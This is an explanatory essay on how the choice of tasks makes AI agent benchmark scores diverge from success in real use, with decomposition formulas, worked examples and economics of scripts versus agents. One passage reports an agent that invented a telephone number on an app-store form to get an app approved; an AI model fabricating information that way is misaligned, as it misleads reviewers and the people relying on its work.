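# How the choice of tasks biases evaluations of AI agents

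## What it means for task selection to bias an evaluation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each set with a scoring method. The headline result is usually the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded, and people considering an agent tend to read that share as a forecast of how often it will succeed for them. The forecast can be wrong even if the scoring is correct, because people who build benchmarks and people who use agents choose tasks for different reasons.

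An accounting firm might have three jobs to do. It has to convert four hundred client files to another format and reconcile a month of supplier invoices with outgoing payments. A partner also wants a draft plan for a difficult client who disliked last year's advice and is late paying for it.

The firm can write an exact specification for the file conversion, where a specification is a statement of what someone wants, including what would count as success. It fits on a page. Every field in the old format has a place in the new one, and a conversion succeeds if the new file opens with the right values in it. A script can do this task. Scripts, rules and fixed workflows that do a task without a language model (the text-trained system at the core of an agent) are called conventional automation.

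Most of the invoices also follow rules, but sometimes a supplier bills two orders together, leaves a field blank, or applies a discount that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes a similar case, in which an automated expense system freezes because the field for a new vendor is empty, while an agent could reason about how to proceed. OpenAI sells agents, so the comparison favors them, but fixed rules do have this weakness. As a middle course, a rule-based workflow can call a language model for one step, such as classifying an odd invoice, and then continue by rule. OpenAI does not count that as an agent, since the model does no planning.

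The client plan is an underspecified task, meaning one whose instructions leave out requirements that the person asking cares about. The partner has not said whether to raise the unpaid bill or how much risk this client will tolerate. More detail helps up to a point. OpenAI contrasts the request "Plan my team's quarterly offsite" with a longer version that asks for three to five venues within 50 miles, room for 25 people, a comparison table and an agenda with a set number of activities. A program could check nearly all of these requirements, but not whether the team will find the offsite worthwhile, which is presumably its purpose.

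A task is checkable when someone can establish success quickly and with little effort, usually with a program. An automatic grader is a program that marks an agent's output as a pass or a fail. For software, it is often a set of tests that the new code must pass. Work meets a different standard, acceptance, when someone who would use or maintain it judges it good enough to use. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review code changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their verdicts. Task selection determines which work gets marked, so it can mislead even when the grader and the maintainers agree on how to mark it.

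### The claim and its separate parts

An evaluation is optimistic when its score is higher than the acceptance rate on deployed tasks, the tasks an agent receives in actual use. The argument that task selection makes agent evaluations optimistic starts from three statements:

- Exactly specified work goes to ordinary software.
- Agents therefore receive work whose success is harder to judge.
- People build benchmarks from work whose success is easy to judge.

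Any of these could be false while the others hold. For example, many offices have nobody who can write a script, and such an office may well give its file conversion to an agent because one is available. The tasks it gives the agent would then be more like benchmark tasks than the argument implies.

The evidence that exactly specified tasks go to ordinary software is mostly advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* tells developers to look first at workflows that have resisted automation, such as refund approvals, vendor security reviews whose rules have grown unmanageable, and home insurance claims. For anything else, it says, "a deterministic solution may suffice". This is sensible advice, but it comes from a vendor and doesn't record how organisations decide whether to give a task to software, an agent or a person.

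Work that resisted automation is not necessarily hard to judge. An insurance claim may be too hard for a rules engine because the documents arrive as free text, yet a clerk could compare the agent's payout with the correct figure in seconds. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study based partly on interviews with teams that run agents, offers some evidence that work that is hard to write rules for is also hard to judge. Human evaluation dominated among these teams, at 74%. Coding was a rare case in which compilers and test suites gave quick answers; a team with insurance agents learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients. But the interviewees also had more mundane reasons for going without benchmarks: regulated industries lack public data, and each client wanted its own tools and its own local dialogue. These obstacles make success expensive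 to test, but they don't make it unclear whether an agent succeeded.

There is much stronger evidence that benchmark builders prefer easily judged work, since they recommend it openly. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and says that a good task is, among other things, verifiable and well-specified. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a good task as one on which two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. The client plan would not meet that standard, because two partners in the same firm could easily disagree about it. *OmniStepBench* (2026) took candidate tasks from 22 public benchmarks, and its builders began by removing every task for which they could not define the required output explicitly or find a reliable scorer. They finished with 233 tasks.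 The builders of the source benchmarks had presumably already filtered their tasks in a similar way.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto the US labour market and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of employment. They attribute this to methodological convenience, since builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify. This explanation is an inference, not a measurement, but it fits what the builders recommend.

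Evaluators have good reasons to choose tasks that are precisely specified and can be graded automatically. A vague task adds noise to a score. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench which showed that an agent could fail through no fault of its own, because a task asked for a script without naming a file path and the tests then looked for the script at one particular path. Cost also favors automatic grading. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over a few graded by hand, but the same list tells developers to mirror their real-world task distribution. A firm whose real tasks include client plans cannot easily do both. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a decision to automate grading can create "selection pressure" towards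 whatever a machine can readily score. It advises evaluators to make that decision deliberately, as part of the design.

### When selection produces an error

Suppose a pollster telephones households only on weekday mornings, and so reaches many pensioners and few people with office jobs. A poll on whether the state pension should rise will overstate support, and calling ten times as many households on weekday mornings would not fix that. The same sample will be about right on which month people were born in, because birth month has nothing to do with being at home on a weekday morning. A lopsided sample biases the result only when whatever got people into the sample is connected with the answer.

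The same condition applies to agents. Say an agent gets 80% of easily judged tasks right, and a benchmark contains nothing else. If the agent gets 50% of hard-to-judge tasks right, the score overstates its success in any office that gives it both kinds. If it gets 80% of the hard-to-judge tasks right as well, the score is accurate however narrow the benchmark. At 90% the score is too low. So the three statements about who receives which work are not enough to establish optimism. Agents must also do worse on the work that is hard to judge. (How much worse, and how much of that work an office has, fixes the size of this part of the gap.)

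Careful statistical analysis of a benchmark cannot show how an agent would perform on tasks unlike those in it. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy rightly have wider error bars, but if no question in the benchmark resembles the client plan, they don't cover the client plan either.

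The way agents are trained gives one reason to expect them to do worse on hard-to-judge work. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good mark, so the tasks must be ones that can be marked. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade are quick to verify and have agreed right answers. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, make the related point that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough for developers to optimise for. If both are right, agents get the most practice on the kind of work that benchmarks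 contain. They may still do only slightly worse on other work, because a model that learned to reason by solving checkable problems could carry much of that skill over to problems that are hard to check.

The most direct measurement is in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR study. The researchers rated tasks on 16 properties they expected to make real work harder than test work, and added these up to give each task a messiness score. The properties included poor specification, unclear success criteria and the need to coordinate several streams of work at once. In one of the two task suites, agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, and mean success was roughly 8.1% lower for each extra point.

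This supports the condition, with some reservations. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, so the study included no tasks from the messier half of the scale. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, where success often can't be scored by an algorithm. The agents date from 2025 or earlier and are several generations old. The messiness score also combines features that make a task hard to judge, such as poor specification, with features that mainly make it hard to do, such as real-time coordination.

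### Hard to do and hard to evaluate

People often run those two properties together, perhaps because the client plan has both. They come apart easily.

Looking up a company's third-quarter revenue is easy to do and easy to evaluate, since a program can compare the answer with the published figure. Factoring is hard to do and easy to evaluate. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Inventing a diet, an example from Wei, is easy to do and hard to evaluate. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a population. Due diligence for a company acquisition is hard to do and hard to evaluate. It takes skill, and Anthropic notes that experts may disagree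 about whether a piece of research is comprehensive.

The distinction matters because benchmark builders respond to rising scores by making tasks harder to do, which doesn't necessarily bring them closer to real work. *OmniStepBench* separately filtered its single-step tasks for difficulty by running a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, three times on each and discarding those it solved every time. The remaining tasks are hard to do and easy to evaluate, like factoring. Much of an accounting firm's work, by contrast, is easy to do, and some of that easy work is hard to evaluate.

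The two kinds of selection can also push a score in opposite directions. Leaving out tasks that are hard to judge raises the score if agents are worse at them, while leaving out easy tasks lowers it. A benchmark whose builders did both may overstate or understate an agent's success in a given office, and readers can't tell which from the builders' methods alone.

People can also make a task easier to evaluate by doing some work beforehand. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a thorough set of tests does the same for some programming problems. Similarly, the accounting firm could write down what its partners look for in a client plan, which would make part of the plan checkable.

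### Why the direction of the error matters

Buyers use scores to choose products. NIST expects the readers of evaluation reports to include business decision-makers and procurement specialists, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) connects good evaluation practice with decisions about which products to buy and how to introduce them. A buyer who trusts an inflated score may give an agent work it will get wrong, or assign too few people to check the results.

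Forecasters use scores to estimate how fast AI is advancing. Kapoor and colleagues note that industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts widely cite METR's graph of the length of tasks that agents can complete. A constant error harms a forecast less than a growing one, because it shifts the predicted date without changing the estimated rate of progress. The messiness study is mildly reassuring on this point, because success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. METR still advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence.

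Safety evaluators in AI companies and government use scores to decide whether a system is safe to release, while buyers use them to decide whether a system can automate a particular task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites both uses. Overestimating an agent's ability is the more cautious error in a safety evaluation, but the more reckless one in a buyer's evaluation. For example, if a test of whether an agent can break into computer networks gives too high a score, the developer adds safeguards it did not need or delays a release, which costs money. If the score is too low, the developer releases a dangerous system. But if a test of whether an agent can reliably reconcile invoices gives too high a score, the firm stops checking the invoices, whereas if the score is too low, it keeps paying clerks to do the work.

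Optimistic scores can also be harmful in safety work, because some safety tests measure reliability. If evaluators test how dependably an agent refuses to help with an attack, and they use only requests that are easy to grade, the score may be inflated. Relying on it would be as reckless as relying on an inflated score for the invoices.

The choice of statistic also depends on the purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. When the risk is a dangerous capability, the worst case is the agent's best performance, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks are poorly suited to finding it. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. The agent invented a telephone number for one of the forms and the app's sound switch does nothing,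 but the app went on sale after one avoidable human intervention. That single success mattered to Apple, which may face a flood of machine-made submissions, and the researchers told the company four weeks before they published. But a firm would learn very little from this trial about how often an agent would get its apps approved.

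## Breaking the gap between test score and success in use into parts

Suppose the accounting firm buys an agent that scored 78% on a benchmark, but its staff accept only 50% of the agent's work. The benchmark's tests may have been lenient. The office may be harder to work in than the test environment, with missing files and instructions buried in emails. Or the firm may be giving the agent different kinds of tasks from those in the benchmark. Stricter tests would fix lenient grading but not missing files, so the firm needs a way to estimate how many of the 28 points come from each cause.

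Demographers have had a method for this since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide the difference between two populations' rates into parts. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, note that the method needs only shares and rates, not individual records. The firm could therefore apply it to a tally of tasks and outcomes without reopening the client files.

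Machine-learning researchers use similar splits. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The drop could occur because Maryland has more people of the kinds the model predicts badly, or because similar people have different job prospects there. Their method estimates how much each contributes.

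### From the score to success in use

To apply this to agents, sort tasks into types. Each type has five numbers:

- b is the type's share of the benchmark.
- d is its share of deployed tasks.
- g is the automatic pass rate, the share of the agent's outputs that the grader passes.
- a is the acceptance rate under test conditions, the share of those same outputs that a user or maintainer would accept.
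- r is the acceptance rate in use.

The benchmark score is Σbg, which means multiplying each type's pass rate by its share of the benchmark and adding up the results. Success in use is Σdr. Two imaginary quantities lie between them. Σba is the score the agent would get if people judged its benchmark outputs, and Σbr is the acceptance rate the firm would see if it gave the agent the benchmark's mix of tasks in its own office. Adding and subtracting both leaves the gap unchanged:

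gap = Σbg − Σdr = (Σbg − Σba) + (Σba − Σbr) + (Σbr − Σdr)

Collecting the terms gives:

**gap = Σb(g − a) + Σb(a − r) + Σ(b − d)r**

Here Σb(g − a) is the grading error, the difference between the grader's verdicts and people's verdicts on the same outputs. Σb(a − r) is the effect of conditions, the difference between acceptance in the test environment and acceptance at work. Σ(b − d)r is the composition effect, the part of the gap that comes from a difference in task mix.

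The accounting firm might sort its tasks into exactly specified ("exact") and underspecified ("vague") ones. All the numbers for the firm and its agents in this section are made up for illustration.

| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark share, b | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Deployed share, d | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Automatic pass rate, g | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Acceptance under test conditions, a | 0.60 | 0.40 |
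| Acceptance in use, r | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.78, and success in use is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.50. If people judged the benchmark outputs, they would accept 0.58 of them, so the grading error is 0.78 − 0.58 = 0.20. The same mix of tasks in the office would give an acceptance rate of 0.62, so the difference in conditions is 0.58 − 0.62 = −0.04. Replacing the benchmark's mix with the firm's own lowers acceptance from 0.62 to 0.50, so the composition effect is 0.12. The whole gap is 0.20 − 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.28.

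In this example, task mix accounts for less than half of the gap, and grading error accounts for most of the rest. A grading error of 0.20 is plausible. When METR (2026) had maintainers review agents' code, the grader's pass rate was about 24 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate.

The difference in conditions is negative because the agent does better on exact tasks in the office than in the test, and exact tasks make up most of the benchmark. Perhaps in the office it can ask a clerk what a code on an invoice means. The agents in METR's review had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments. Agents' code could well be accepted more often in use than in a test.

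Success in use could also be far lower than the test score. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) re-analysed a trial in which members of the public consulted language models about medical problems. Given complete descriptions by doctors, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% with patients' own descriptions and to 64% when patients described their problems over several messages. Once the patients had to reach a conclusion themselves, only 34% of the answers were right. The paper attributes this last drop of 30 points to the human step and argues that better benchmarks alone could not remove it. These models were answering questions, not working as agents, but people also have to do something with an agent's output.

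The composition effect can occur even when everyone agrees on how well the agent does each task. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Gans gives the example of a bridge that alternates between sturdy spans of 2 metres and sagging spans of 8 metres. An engineer who counts each span equally gets an average length of 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. The two averages differ only in how they weight the spans.

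### What the split depends on

Matching the benchmark's task mix to the firm's would shrink the gap by 0.08, less than the composition effect of 0.12. With half its tasks vague, the benchmark would give a score of 0.70, and the gap would fall from 0.28 to 0.20. The composition effect is larger because its formula multiplies the change in mix by the difference in acceptance rates in use between exact and vague tasks, which is 0.30. The score depends on automatic pass rates, which differ by only 0.20.

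The order of the steps matters in the same way, although it doesn't change the total gap of 0.28. If the firm changes the task mix before it changes the conditions, the composition effect is 0.08 and the difference in conditions is zero. Kitagawa's two-part version avoids choosing an order by averaging the weights, which here gives a composition effect of 0.10 and a difference in conditions of −0.02. Kitagawa also offered a version with a separate interaction term for the amount that depends on the order. Raman and colleagues warn that their own split depends on the order too, and treat it as a guide to which assumptions to test rather than an exact account, which seems right here as well.

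The choice of task types also matters. If the benchmark's vague tasks are only slightly vague and the firm's are very vague, both count as "vague", so the difference shows up as a difference in conditions and the shares b and d don't reflect it. Studies of grading have a similar problem. METR's *Research Update* compared test results with manual review on 18 software issues, all with good tests, and METR cautions that such issues may be more clearly scoped than most. The comparison therefore measures grading error on a selected set of tasks and doesn't estimate the composition effect.

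Some task types may also occur only in the benchmark or only in use. Cai and colleagues point out that one can compare performance only on inputs that occur in both. Suppose the benchmark contains payroll tasks but the firm does all of its payroll with scripts, so it has no acceptance rate in use for payroll. The firm can still calculate the total gap, because the unknown rate cancels out of the formula, but it cannot tell how much of the gap comes from conditions and how much from composition.

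When results vary a lot between types, a pooled rate may describe none of them. In *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), Ding, Liu and colleagues tested four systems that choose packaged instructions, called skills, for agents. A skill that conflicted with the request appeared in the top three results for 74–88% of queries drawn from existing task collections, compared with 10–12% of queries of a more controlled kind. The pooled rates of 34–39% depend heavily on how many queries of each kind the benchmark contains.

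### How routing sets the deployed mix

The firm's own decisions determine d. Suppose it has 100 tasks, 60 exact and 40 vague. It uses scripts for 45 of the exact tasks, which leaves 15 exact and 40 vague, so 73% of the remaining tasks are vague. Its managers then decide that 25 of the vague tasks are too delicate for an agent and give them to people. Agents receive the other 15 exact and 15 vague tasks, so the vague share falls to 50%.

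| Illustrative routing | Exact | Vague | Vague share | Success in use | Composition effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get everything | 60 | 40 | 40% | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Scripts take 45 exact tasks | 15 | 40 | 73% | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Managers also keep 25 vague tasks | 15 | 15 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The scripts widen the gap by about 10 points, although neither the agent nor the benchmark has changed, and the managers' caution narrows it by about 7. Considering only conventional automation therefore overstates the bias in any firm that is also careful about what it delegates.

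The agents' mix of tasks depends on the fraction of each type that managers pass on to them. Here managers pass on 25% of the exact tasks and 37.5% of the vague ones, so the agents' work is vaguer than the firm's work as a whole. If the managers kept 30 vague tasks instead of 25, the agents' mix would be 40% vague, the same as the firm's. To bring it down to the benchmark's 10%, they would have to keep about 38 of the 40 vague tasks.

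Routing can change r as well as d. The table uses a 35% success rate for vague tasks whichever ones the managers keep, as if they chose at random. At that rate, agents would succeed on 14 of the 40 vague tasks and fail on 26. Managers who could predict every outcome would keep 25 of the tasks agents would fail and hand over the other 15, including all 14 that agents would complete. Success in use would then be about 0.79, slightly above the benchmark score. Real managers can't predict outcomes that well, but any skill at spotting likely failures narrows the gap. Gans makes a similar point about the bridge: a walker who can see the supports can cross the short spans and stay off the long ones. Scripts may widen the gap, since they presumably take the most regular of the exact tasks and leave the awkward ones to agents.

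### When the benchmark is accurate or pessimistic

With two task types the composition effect simplifies, because the shares must add up to 1:

composition effect = (b₁ − d₁)(r₁ − r₂)

For the firm, the composition effect is (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.12. The effect is zero if the benchmark has the same mix of tasks as deployment, or if agents do equally well on both types in use. It is negative if the benchmark has too few tasks of the type that agents do better on in use. With more than two types, having too many tasks of one type that agents do well on can offset having too many of another that they do badly on, so a benchmark whose mix is very different from deployment may still have a composition effect of zero.

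A benchmark is optimistic when the three parts add up to more than zero, so the composition effect alone doesn't determine whether it is optimistic. With the firm's original acceptance rates, no task mix could make the benchmark pessimistic. Even if the agent received only exact tasks, its success in use would be 0.65, below its benchmark score of 0.78.

A benchmark can also understate an agent's success in use. Suppose its builders removed most of the easy tasks, but an office still has many of them. The task types are now easy and hard, and the illustrative values, in that order, are b = (0.2, 0.8), d = (0.7, 0.3), g = (0.90, 0.45), a = (0.85, 0.40) and r = (0.90, 0.50). The score is 0.54 and success in use is 0.78, a gap of −24 points. The grader is still lenient, with a grading error of 0.05. But the difference in conditions is −0.09, because the office gives the agent more help than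 the test does, and the composition effect is −0.20.

Grading error can also be negative. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than to accept every valid solution. Correct work then fails, which makes g lower than a.

### What happens to rankings

A buyer choosing between two agents may only need to know which will succeed more often. If both scores are 28 points too high, the better agent still comes out ahead. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar case for rankings on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model's error rate on ImageNet does not reliably predict its error rate on other collections, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the others. This evidence is about transfer between image benchmarks, and the step from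 a benchmark to office work is bigger.

Rankings are reliable only if the gap is about the same for every agent. Two agents swap places when the difference between their gaps favours the worse agent and is larger than the true difference in their success.

Correcting grading errors has changed the rankings on coding benchmarks. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. The leading agent's score fell by 16.6 points, from 78.8% to 62.2%, while the runner-up's fell by 12.0 points, from 77.4% to 65.4%. The 4.6-point difference between these drops was larger than the leader's original 1.4-point lead, and the leader fell to fifth place. Smaller corrections can also change rankings. An earlier effort, *UTBoost* (2025), found 169 wrongly passed solutions among all the entries on the same benchmark, and correcting them changed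 24.4% of the rankings. Both studies still graded agents with tests, so neither shows how users would rank them.

Entries at the top of a leaderboard are often so close that a tiny difference in bias can change their order. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 issues, and that six more were within 14 issues of them. It compared 29 pairs of leading entries and found no statistically significant difference within any pair.

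The task mix can change which agent ranks higher even if the grader treats them identically. Call the firm's agent A, and suppose a rival, B, has illustrative pass rates of 0.73 on both exact and vague tasks. Its acceptance rates in use are 0.58 on exact tasks and 0.48 on vague ones. For each type, B's pass rate exceeds its acceptance rate by the same amount as A's does. A wins on the benchmark, 0.78 to 0.73, but B wins in the office, 0.53 to 0.50, because B is better at vague tasks and the office has more of them. The composition effect is 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B. A buyer therefore can't assume that an unrepresentative task mix distorts all agents' scores equally.

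*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limits how much a mismatch between the task mix in a benchmark and the mix in use can change one model's lead over another. It places every task on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measures the mismatch W as the smallest average distance tasks would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. If the difference between two models' success rates changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, switching mixes changes the lead by at most L × W. A model that leads by more than L × W on the benchmark therefore also leads in use, and vice versa.

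The bound also applies to the firm if we put exact tasks at 0 and vague tasks at 1, which makes the mismatch 0.4. In use, A is 7 points ahead of B on exact tasks and 13 points behind on vague ones, so L is 0.20 and the bound is 0.08. A's benchmark lead of 0.05 is smaller than the bound, so it doesn't guarantee that A leads in use.

Sun and colleagues compared 25 benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty, a neutral default rather than anybody's actual workload, and found a mismatch of at least 0.10 in ten of them. Three agent benchmarks, GAIA, CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench-Mini, were closer to even, at 0.036 to 0.084. All three might still be a poor match for a firm whose work is mostly easy.

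### What happens to trends

If the gap between test score and success in use stays constant, both follow the same trend. But the gap may change, because a benchmark usually keeps the same mix of tasks for years, while office workers change the mix they give agents whenever they write a script to handle a task or learn to trust the agents.

Suppose that a year later A's successor is 10 points better on every kind of task, by both the grader's standard and the firm's. Its benchmark score is 0.88. Encouraged, the managers give it a larger share of vague tasks, which now make up 80% of its work. Its success in use is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.51, only one point higher than before, and the gap has grown from 0.28 to 0.37. Someone looking only at the firm's records would conclude that the agent had barely improved.

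Vaupel and Canudas-Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* proves a formula for separating direct change from change in composition. The same kind of split, applied to the firm with weights averaged over the two years, gives a direct improvement of 10 points and a compositional loss of 9. The records can also mislead in the other direction. If the managers had cut vague tasks to 20% of the original agent's work, success in use would have risen from 0.50 to 0.59 without any improvement in the agent.

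Benchmarks may also miss progress. If an agent improved by 20 points on vague tasks alone, success in the original office would rise by 10 points but the benchmark score by only 2. A benchmark with no vague tasks would not show the improvement, however often evaluators ran it. Sun and colleagues found that AIME24 and AIME25, two mathematics benchmarks that developers use to monitor training, also leave out ranges of difficulty. The five widest ranges without a question covered about half of the researchers' difficulty scale.

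After revising its set of tasks, METR described the trend in its graph of task lengths as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". But when METR (2026) combined its old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for later models, the doubling time was still 196 days.

Grading error may also be growing. In METR's review of agents' code, the rate at which maintainers accepted the code rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the rate at which it passed automatic tests. METR rightly calls this weak evidence. When it kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

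## Choosing between a script, an agent and a person

In the hundred-task example, the accounting firm used scripts for most of the exact tasks, so the agent's tasks were vaguer on average. Whether real firms divide work this way depends on what ordinary software can do and on what scripts, agents and people cost. Economists worked out much of the theory behind this choice before AI agents were on the market.

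### Work that follows explicit rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A modern payroll program also follows instructions that someone wrote beforehand for each case.

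The word "routine" is slightly misleading, because here it means that someone can write down the rules for a task, not that the task is easy or dull. Most adults can read scrawled handwriting on a cheque, but in 2003 the three economists classed this as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is routine, although most people would find it harder.

They took their explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor (2014) points out in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that conventional programming means telling a computer exactly how to do a job, so people can't program a task if they can't say how they do it. Suppose a programmer wants software to recognise chairs and requires legs, a seat and a back. Some chairs have no back, so the programmer makes the back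 optional, but then tables count as chairs. A schoolchild can recognise chairs more reliably than this without being able to explain how.

If people can write down the rules, the choice between a worker and a computer comes down to price. Autor and colleagues model an economy's output as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computing, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula simply adds routine labour to computing, an hour of routine work can earn no more than the computing that would replace it. As computing gets cheaper, that wage falls and workers move into nonroutine tasks. Those tasks become more valuable, because a manager with cheap, plentiful figures can make better decisions.

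US data from 1960 to 1998 fit the model fairly well. An industry whose share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher for computer use in 1997. Measured in percentiles of the 1960 distribution, the average worker's input of routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points between 1970 and 1998, while nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. But the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use across 140 industries. The data also describe people moving out of work that computers could do. Agents may likewise end up with the tasks that scripts can't do, but we can't test this with data that end in 1998.

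Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, still uses Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, argues that AI can support decisions by combining rules with acquired experience, which people mostly cannot write down.

However, Polanyi's point is about how to do a task, and some tasks that are hard to write rules for are still easy to check, like the insurance claims described earlier. The schoolchild who can't define a chair could still check whether a program had identified one correctly. Machine learning relies on this ability. Developers collect examples that people have labelled, and the software infers the pattern statistically without anyone stating a rule.

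Firms can also change a task until rules are enough, which Autor calls environmental control. Car factories use robots to install windscreens because an assembly line is predictable, but companies that replace broken windscreens send technicians. The accounting firm could make its suppliers bill through an online form with compulsory fields, which would turn many of its awkward invoices into exact tasks. A machine doesn't have to do everything the worker did. Autor and colleagues observe that cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work although they can't verify signatures or make polite conversation.

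### When a script pays for itself

Even if the firm could script a task, the script may not be worth the money. Suppose a script costs $6,000 to build and $0.01 a run, while an agent costs $2.00 a run, including paying someone to check its work. Each run of the script saves $1.99, so the script pays for itself after about 3,000 runs (6,000 ÷ 1.99).

If an agent writes the script for $300, the break-even point falls to about 150 runs (300 ÷ 1.99). The table compares the total costs of a job the firm does 12 times (monthly for a year), 400 times (once for each client file) and 4,000 times.

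| Illustrative total cost | 12 runs | 400 runs | 4,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does every run | $24 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Programmer writes a script | $6,000 | $6,004 | $6,040 |
| Agent writes a script | $300 | $304 | $340 |

For the client files, the agent is much cheaper than a script written by a programmer, so a firm that knew of only these two options would give the agent four hundred exact tasks. But the agent can also write the script, so the firm should give it that one programming task instead.

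The $300 has to cover checking that the script works, since a faulty script could repeat the same mistake in all four hundred files. If the file format changes every year and each repair costs another $300, the script is worth keeping only for a job with more than about 150 runs a year. A monthly job would take over twelve years to reach 150 runs, even if nothing ever changed. Exact tasks that come up rarely therefore stay with agents or people, and a small office presumably has many such tasks.

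Cheaper agents can make scripts less worthwhile. If an agent's cost per run falls to $0.50 while the script still costs $300, the break-even point rises to about 610 runs. If both prices halve, the break-even point hardly moves. Exact work shifts from agents to scripts fastest when agents get better at programming without getting much cheaper to run and check.

When an agent writes the scripts that replace some of its work, its task mix depends on whether it is measured by number of tasks or by spending. Suppose the firm gives its agent 1,000 vague tasks and ten exact jobs of 400 runs each, so that 20% of the agent's 5,000 tasks are vague. If the agent then writes a script for each exact job, it is left with the 1,000 vague tasks and ten programming tasks, so 99% of its tasks are vague. But the ten scripts cost $3,000, while the vague tasks cost $2,000 at $2.00 each, so programming accounts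 for 60% of the spending.

A benchmark full of programming tasks seems very unrepresentative of this firm's work by the first measure but reasonable by the second. The count of tasks is more useful for predicting how often staff will receive bad work. But if the firm wants to know whether its money is well spent, or if one faulty script could ruin four hundred files, the ten programming tasks should get far more weight than 1%.

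### How agents and people do the same work

Agents often write programs without being asked. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents on 16 office tasks, including matching invoices, analysing attendance records, writing a job description and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their clicks, keystrokes and screens. They gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on two models. A language model then grouped the actions of both people and agents into steps with a recognisable purpose, so that the researchers could compare how they worked.

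People and agents mostly followed the same steps in the same order, but they used different tools. Agents wrote or ran code in 93.8% of cases. In most of the other cases, an OpenHands agent seems to have got stuck looking for files and never reached the main part of the task.

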